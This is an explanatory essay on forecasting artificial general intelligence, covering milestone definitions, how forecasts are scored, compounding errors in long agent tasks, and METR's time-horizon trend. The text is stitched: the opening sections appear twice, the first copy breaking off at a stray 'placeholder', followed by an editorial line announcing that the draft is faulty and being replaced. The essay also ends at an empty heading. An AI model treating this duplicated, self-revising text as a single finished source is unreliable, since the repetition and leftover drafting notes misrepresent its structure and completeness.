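# From language models to autonomous agents: why AGI is hard to forecast and how past forecasts have done

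## What exactly is being forecast when people forecast AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly refers to AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have tried since the 1950s to predict when machines will match human ability, and today's forecasts run from 2027 to well into the next century. They vary partly because AGI has no agreed definition. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted the words "AGI has arrived". It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that the AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Without a definition, nobody can judge whether the announcement, or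 a predicted date for AGI, is right or wrong.

### Language models, agents and autonomy

Most current forecasts concern systems built on language models. A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) that developers train first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, a person writes a message, the model replies, and nothing more happens until the person writes again. The person chooses the question, checks the answer for mistakes and puts it to use.

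An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it acts, receives the result and acts again. To fix a bug in a program, for example, the model might first output a command to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the file's contents to the model's next input. The model then outputs an edit, a command to run the tests and, if the tests fail, another edit. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the loop and some form of memory, such as notes that carry over between stages of the work. The same model can therefore be used in both a chatbot and an agent, and an agent with a better scaffold can accomplish more without any change to the model.

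The repair job has a clear goal and a test that a computer can apply. Open-ended autonomy is the ability to pursue a loosely specified goal for days or longer without a person setting up, steering or checking the steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, shows how much that would add. Language models wrote most of the report's prose from outlines supplied by the lead researcher. People then went through dozens of rounds of finding faults, requesting revisions and judging the results. They caught citations to papers that did not exist, distinct concepts that had been conflated, and points repeated across sections. A system with open-ended autonomy would have done this work too, and decided when the report was good enough to publish. Sarma and colleagues thought later versions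 of their method would probably automate much of this coordination.

### The milestones

Sarma and colleagues describe AGI as a family of related concepts. Some definitions concern economically valuable work, some the independent pursuit of goals, some the automation of AI research, and some an upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A system could meet an economic definition and still lack autonomy. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios, has largely stopped using the term when it needs to be precise. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones instead.

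Five milestones recur in the forecasts. Two come from the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest survey. One comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts and skilled forecasters whose answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project defined the other two, which are worded most plainly in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

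| Milestone | Source | What must be true | Physical work | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | Grace and colleagues | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than human workers |
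| AGI, as the expert panel defines it | Forecasting Research Institute | In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Excluded | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Excluded | In the project's model, 5% of the company's computing power |
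| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Excluded | In the project's model, 1% of the company's computing power, besides the allowance for coding |

A system could write, test and repair all the code at an AI company better than the company's engineers do, but choose experiments no better than a new student. It would be an Automated Coder but not a Superhuman AI Researcher, because that milestone also requires what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. It would not be AGI in the panel's sense if good lawyers and accountants still outperformed it. It would also fall well short of HLMI, because it could not install the electrical wiring in a new house, one of the tasks Grace and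 colleagues asked their respondents about. Someone who had predicted "AGI" for the year this system appeared could be right or wrong, depending on which row of the table they had in mind.

Survey respondents put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor about seventy years apart, though the two should arrive at nearly the same time. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also come with the instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could replace every surgeon would count even if no hospital bought one.

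That instruction is easy to lose. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which is the reading that the survey's wording rules out. They also attach the name HLMI to an older and easier standard, from a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical person. In placeholder

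The draft above breaks off at a stray placeholder and has faulty markers in its table. The complete section below replaces it.

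## What exactly is being forecast when people forecast AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have tried to predict when machines will match human ability since the 1950s, and today's forecasts range from 2027 to well into the next century. They differ partly because the term has no agreed definition. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that the AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Without a definition, nobody can judge whether the announcement, or a forecast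 of when AGI will arrive, is right.

### Language models, agents and autonomy

Most current forecasts concern systems that run on language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the model replies to a person's message and then does nothing until the person writes again. The person chooses what to ask, checks the answer for mistakes and puts it to use.

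An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. To repair a faulty program, for example, the model might first output a command to open a file. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's next input. The model then outputs an edit, a command to run the tests and, if the tests fail, another edit. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the loop and some form of memory, such as notes that carry over from one stage of the work to the next. The same model can be used in both a chatbot and an agent, and a better scaffold can let it do more work without any change to the model itself.

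The repair job has a clear goal and a test that a computer can apply. Open-ended autonomy is the ability to pursue a loosely specified goal for days or longer without a person setting up, steering or checking the steps. The way one forecasting report was written gives an idea of how much that would add. For *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had language models write most of the prose from the lead researcher's outlines. People then went through dozens of rounds of finding faults, asking for revisions and judging the results. They caught citations to papers that did not exist, distinct concepts treated as the same, and points repeated across sections. A system with open-ended autonomy would have done that work too, including deciding when the report was good enough to publish.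 The RAND team thought later versions of their method would probably automate much of this coordination.

### The milestones

Sarma and colleagues describe AGI as a family of related concepts. Some definitions concern economically valuable work, while others concern the independent pursuit of goals, the automation of AI research, or an upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A system could meet an economic definition and still lack autonomy. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios, has mostly stopped using the term where precision matters, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones instead.

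Five milestones recur in the forecasts. Two come from the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, including the one described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The other two come from the AI Futures Project and are worded most plainly in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and in a later post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

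| Milestone | Source | What must be true | Physical work | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | Grace and colleagues | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than human workers |
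| AGI, in the expert panel's sense | Forecasting Research Institute | In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Excluded | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Excluded | In the project's model, 5% of the company's computing power |
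| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Excluded | In the project's model, 1% of the company's computing power, besides the allowance for coding |

A system that wrote, tested and repaired all the code at an AI company better than the company's engineers, but chose experiments no better than a new student, would be an Automated Coder. It would not be a Superhuman AI Researcher, because that milestone also requires what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. It would not be AGI in the panel's sense if good lawyers and accountants still outperformed it. It would also fall well short of HLMI, because it could not install the electrical wiring in a new house, one of the tasks Grace and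 colleagues asked their respondents about. Someone who had predicted "AGI" for the year this system appeared could claim success or admit failure, depending on which row of the table they meant.

Respondents put HLMI and full automation of labor about seventy years apart, though the two should arrive at nearly the same time. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could replace every surgeon would count even if no hospital bought one.

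Readers easily miss that instruction. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, a reading that the survey's wording rules out. They also apply the name HLMI to an older, easier standard from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Forecasters also redefine their own milestones. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a superhuman AI researcher had to do the job of the best human researcher faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. By December the project was using the same name without requiring the extra speed or the many copies.

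The distinction between feasibility and adoption matters for other forecasts too. Sarma and colleagues separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The expert panel's definition falls between the first two stages, because a system that its developer keeps in-house would not count. Strictly speaking, the panelists were forecasting the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists.

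Few of these definitions mention how long a system must work unaided. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a widely quoted AGI question with four conditions, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises as both too strict and too lenient. The conditions include robotics, so a system that could do any remote job might fail them, but they don't cover acting over long periods, so a system might pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, includes "complex, months-long projects" in its own definition of AGI. HLMI arguably covers such projects too, if a project counts as a task, but the respondents had to decide for themselves whether it does.

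### How to score a forecast

A careful forecaster gives a range as well as a date. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. An 80% interval runs from the date by which it has a 10% chance to the date by which it has a 90% chance. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for full automation of coding, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. The interval extends five years before the median and more than fifty years after it, so a headline that gives only "2032" leaves out how uncertain the forecast is.

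A group's "median" forecast can mean two things. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the middle answer among its experts. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, and averaged the curves. Their median is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may be a year that no respondent gave.

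Many forecasts are also conditional. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Someone who held exactly those two views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and the chance would reach 50% only some years later. The AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts since August 2026 that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments halted the work, those forecasts would no longer apply, but that wouldn't make them wrong.

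Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Bias and overconfidence can each make it worse. Biased forecasts give dates that are too early or too late overall, while overconfident forecasts give ranges that are too narrow, so events can fall before or after them.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for the dates of ten events, and only four of the events happen within their intervals. A well-calibrated forecaster would get about eight right and, if the questions were independent, would do this badly only about once in 160 attempts. This suggests overconfidence, meaning that the intervals were too narrow for the forecaster's errors. Suppose also that the other six events all happened before their intervals began. If errors were equally likely in either direction, all six would fall on the same side only about once in 32 times, so this is evidence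 of bias, with the forecast dates too late on the whole. If three events had come early and three late, the overconfidence would be just as bad, but there would be no sign of bias.

The two faults interact, because a range in the wrong place misses more often. Suppose each interval ran from 6 to 14 years ahead, the six missed events came after 4 years, and the other four came after 7 to 10. Moving every interval three years earlier would have included all ten events, so the intervals were wide enough and bias caused the misses. Now suppose the misses came after 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years and the hits after 10, 11, 12 and 13. No eight-year interval includes more than six of those events, so that forecaster needed wider ranges as well as earlier dates.

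The odds of one in 160 also hold only if the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about AI seldom are. One training method that works better than expected can speed up progress in coding, mathematics and songwriting together, so six misses may all come from a single mistake.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance, even with its most aggressive author's settings, that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a report by METR that the speed-up had reached about that figure. The model's range was probably too narrow, but one case can't settle this, because events with a 4% chance do happen and the new figure is itself a rough estimate. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, had already said in August that it felt "too confident", as the AI Futures Project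 recorded at the time. Halstead therefore cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Both changes allowed more room for a later arrival, but progress then appeared to be faster than the model had forecast.

Distinguishing bad luck from bad calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. A forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 can't be shown wrong before 2047, and even then a single outcome would be weak evidence of the forecaster's calibration. Most of the scoring possible in 2026 therefore relies on nearer and narrower predictions, such as when AI would manage a particular task or reach a particular test score.

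## Why does skill at answering questions not translate directly into long independent work?

A language model that answers nearly every question correctly can still fail at a job made up of a hundred such questions. In a chat, a person can catch a wrong answer before acting on it. An agent builds each step on the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Long work also requires skills that short questions hardly test, such as remembering last week's decisions, learning a client's habits and working out what the client wants.

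### Accumulating errors

If a job has n steps, an agent gets each step right independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job, then the agent completes the job with probability p^n. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy completes it about 90% of the time, even though the two would score almost the same on a test of single questions.

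*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to one half. The length is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy on each step. This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore allows a task ten times as long, so progress can seem to stall on short tests while the length of feasible work is growing quickly.

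Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has used the same formula to argue that language models are a dead end. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In his slides for a September 2025 seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun wrote "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)". He acknowledged in a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, that the formula relies on "a very strong assumption", that errors are independent.

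Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is sound, but it describes a real system only if errors are independent and the system can't recover from them. In a LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that models can recover, because a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong estimate, revise it and still finish with the right answer. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and never recovers has a 37% chance of success over 100 steps. If it fixes nine in ten of those errors in time, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of success rises to 90%.

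Most tokens may also matter very little. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that these tokens carry most of the risk of error. If every token in a 1,000-token answer had a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer would almost never be right. If only ten tokens carried that risk, it would be right about 90% of the time. The paper draws on other people's measurements, and nobody has yet fitted its model to a single set of data.

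However, language models don't automatically correct their own mistakes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that they reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else, yet miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89%, so the models largely had the ability to correct themselves but needed something to trigger it.

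Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table that matched words to numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of the smaller ones had gone wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. The researchers then planted false totals in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less vulnerable. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. In a related test, which asked for the whole sum at once, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, it would have made at most about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

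A scaffold can also correct a model's errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs and which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. For each move, their system asked the model repeatedly in fresh calls and accepted an answer once it led every other answer by k votes. In their simplified analysis, which assumes only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer wins with probability p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k), where p is the accuracy of each vote. With 99% accuracy and a lead of four, the vote would pick the wrong move about once in 96 million moves, so the system would finish the puzzle without error about 99% of the time. The actual system used relatively small models and finished without error.

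That result is strong evidence against the claim that long chains must fail, but it is less informative about ordinary work. The researchers had already divided the puzzle into steps, and the right answer to each step was more likely than any single wrong one. Few projects come divided this way. Without such help, agents' success often decays roughly as the formula predicts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs, and a constant loss per step fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance tended to hold up until a critical length and then collapse.

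### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's measurements. METR rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, and an agent's 50% horizon, T, is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

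S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

The chance of success halves with each additional T of task length, so it is one half at T, a quarter at 2T and an eighth at 3T. Setting S(t) equal to s shows that the longest task an agent can do with success rate s is t = T × log₂(1/s). The horizon is about 0.32T for 80% reliability and about T/69 for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could therefore do tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, but only about nine minutes with 99%.

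Ord's evidence was suggestive. Judging by eye, he found that the half-life curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, and he called for a formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, while the half-life model predicts 0.32.

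People did better on long tasks than the half-life curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. The curve predicts 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord mistakenly gave 6.25%, so the gap is even wider than he thought. People may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, or the result may come from averaging people of very different ability.

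In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra number, k, that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a k below 1 means that failure becomes less likely the further the agent gets. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in February, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and putting the typical k for agents at about 0.6.

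The change makes high reliability look much harder to reach. With a k of 0.6, the agent with a ten-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute, instead of nine minutes. But METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and according to Ord it puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. So nobody has a firm estimate of how long an agent can work at the reliability that many jobs require.

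A falling curve also doesn't show what happens inside a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have one of ten hours. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then imply 26% success at four hours, but the agent would actually achieve 41%, because nearly all the successes would come from the easier kind. The failure rate would seem to fall with time even though it was constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that single runs can't distinguish such a mixture from a rate that really falls. Jacob Hilton offers another alternative in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. Agents would then fail at long tasks because those tasks are harder, and the number of steps would matter less.

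Zhao also tested an assumption behind all these survival curves, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Two small open models had to apply a list of multiplications and additions in order. One of them, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48, even though those first 24 steps were identical. Most of the difference came from the longer list in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Lengthening a task can therefore make each step harder as well as adding more of them. These were arithmetic exercises on small models, so the size of the effect in real work with stronger models remains unknown.

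### Consistency from one run to the next

A 50% success rate can describe an agent that always succeeds on half its tasks or one that succeeds half the time on every task. The first agent would pass half the tasks five times in a row, while the second would do so on only 3% of them. Real agents fall in between. METR found that on tasks of about one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

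A Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan has studied this most closely. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. There were 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved web browsing and files, and 26 customer-service tasks, and each model attempted every task five times. Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the assistant tasks. Agents that solved a task once often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

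Part of this finding follows from how the group measures consistency. For an agent that succeeds at a task with probability p, the score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore falls from 1 to 0, and would return to 1 if it went on to solve the task every time. Low scores are therefore partly to be expected while agents are still learning to do a set of tasks, but they remain a problem for unsupervised use. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

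### Memory and learning on the job

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while it works. Information about the current job therefore has to be in the text the model receives at each step, called the context, which has a maximum length. When the material exceeds that length, the scaffold must delete or summarise older parts. If the summary leaves out why a team rejected a design in the first week, the agent may propose that design again in the third.

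Larger models handle the simpler part of this problem better. When Sinha and colleagues gave models an error-free record, the smaller ones still got worse over 100 turns, but the largest remained almost perfect. Well-chosen summaries also help. Meyerson and colleagues gave each model call only the information needed for the next move, and Zhao found that restarting the arithmetic halfway, from a correct intermediate value, brought error rates back to those of a short task. Both methods depend on knowing which facts will matter later and whether they are correct, which is easy in a puzzle but much harder in a company.

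The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has since moved to much earlier forecasts, focused on learning in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel argued that people are valuable at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A model may start out better than a new employee, but it won't improve over six months on the job as the employee does. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, which would teach no one to play, however good the notes were.

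Developers do rely on such notes, which have the clear advantage that a lesson written down once can go to every copy of an agent. Patel's objection was that much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words. In METR's tests, the best-known measurements, both people and agents come to each task as newcomers, and METR likens its task lengths to the time a new hire or outside contractor would need. By May 2026 the strongest agents were so capable that METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. That is great progress by a newcomer's standard, but it doesn't show how an agent would compare with someone who had spent a year on the project.

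### Unstated goals and missing feedback

An exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it, but a manager who asks for "a plan for the Madrid office" may not mention a budget, a colleague to keep happy or a previous plan to avoid repeating. The agent must infer these things or know to ask.

Models can struggle with even clear instructions when the wording changes. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each request in five ways without altering its meaning, and also simulated technical faults, such as tool errors. Most models handled the faults well, but many were noticeably sensitive to the rewording. The newest models generally did somewhat better. This is a mild version of the problem, since every reworded request still contained the whole goal.

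Vague goals and other test errors can also make agents look worse than they are. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original customer-service test, 24 had wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or other errors. Accuracy rose substantially for all the models when the researchers left those tasks out, because some of the earlier failures had come from faults in the test.

Agents correct mistakes best when they get clear feedback. A crash reveals a programming error immediately, but a badly chosen supplier may cause no trouble for months. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read a sample of failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and a later one. The early agent tended to repeat whatever had failed, while the later one was much better at changing course after an error. But agents still seemed to struggle when feedback was unclear or when they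 had to seek out information.

Without outside feedback, an agent has to judge its own work. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but on the assistant tasks the agents had not become better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest had become worse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which results need checking.

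### Uneven skill and checkable answers

Models are much better at some tasks than others, and their strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. Ord notes that they fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, yet quickly finish rote mathematics that would take a person a very long time. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. A long job usually draws on several skills, and the agent's weakest one can determine whether it succeeds. If an agent has a 99.5% chance of getting through each of 19 stages and a 30% chance at the twentieth, it finishes the job about 27% of the time, and testing it on only the first 19 would not reveal the weakness.

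Training explains part of the unevenness. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This requires a score that is quick and cheap to produce and hard to earn without solving the problem. Mathematics problems with known answers and code with automatic tests meet those conditions, so a developer can run millions of attempts. But a company testing a new pricing strategy may have to wait three months for one ambiguous result. Abilities learned on checkable problems carry over somewhat to other work, but they improve fastest on problems the developer can score and on others like them.

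Tests also favour problems with answers that a computer can mark. Ord lists automatic scoring among the reasons why METR's tasks may not represent real work, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. A model's good answer to a hard mathematics question is therefore weak evidence that it could run a small office for a month.

A chat can also understate what a model can do as an agent, because it leaves out the tools, tests and repeated attempts with which an agent can correct a poor first answer. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, DeepSeek's V3 model could not chain even a handful of steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the version trained to reason first, managed more than 100. The scaffold can matter just as much. The team behind Princeton University's *HAL*, a public ranking of agents, first ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the CORE-Bench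 benchmark with a scaffold the team had chosen. With a newer scaffold built on Anthropic's coding tool, and after the team had corrected a few grading errors, the same model did so much better that the team declared the benchmark solved.

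## How do researchers extrapolate to longer tasks, and how far can the trend be trusted?

Developers solve benchmarks quickly, as they did with CORE-Bench, and a solved benchmark can't measure further progress. Benchmark scores also have no natural unit, so nobody can tell from a rise from 40% to 60% on a coding test when agents will manage a week's work. METR's time horizon avoids both problems by expressing an agent's ability as a length of human working time. The AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

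### From timed tasks to a trend

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

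METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR had no human times, its researchers estimated the length.

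Agents then attempt every task, about eight times each in the original study, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, shows how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for an 80% chance gives the 80% horizon:

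80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

An agent with h = 2 hours and β = 1 would succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this chart means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but grew at almost exactly the same pace.

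The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for two hours. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. An example of a long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

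### How the growth rate has changed

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* still gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. For models released since 2023, it gives 131 days (4.3 months), compared with 165 days on the old suite. For models released since 2024, it gives 89 days.

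Much of the change since 2023 came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early points and higher late ones make the line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considered the new suite better overall.

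METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and reports on a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures second-hand, from The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

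The faster rate has also predicted progress better over the past year or so. On the revised suite, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best model to about six and a half hours a year later, and doubling every 4.3 months to about 14 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The comparison is biased toward the 4.3-month figure, since METR calculated it in January 2026, when most of the results from those twelve months were already available. But METR had already noticed in 2025 that o3 was above the long-run trend, and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

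### When would agents reach a month of work?

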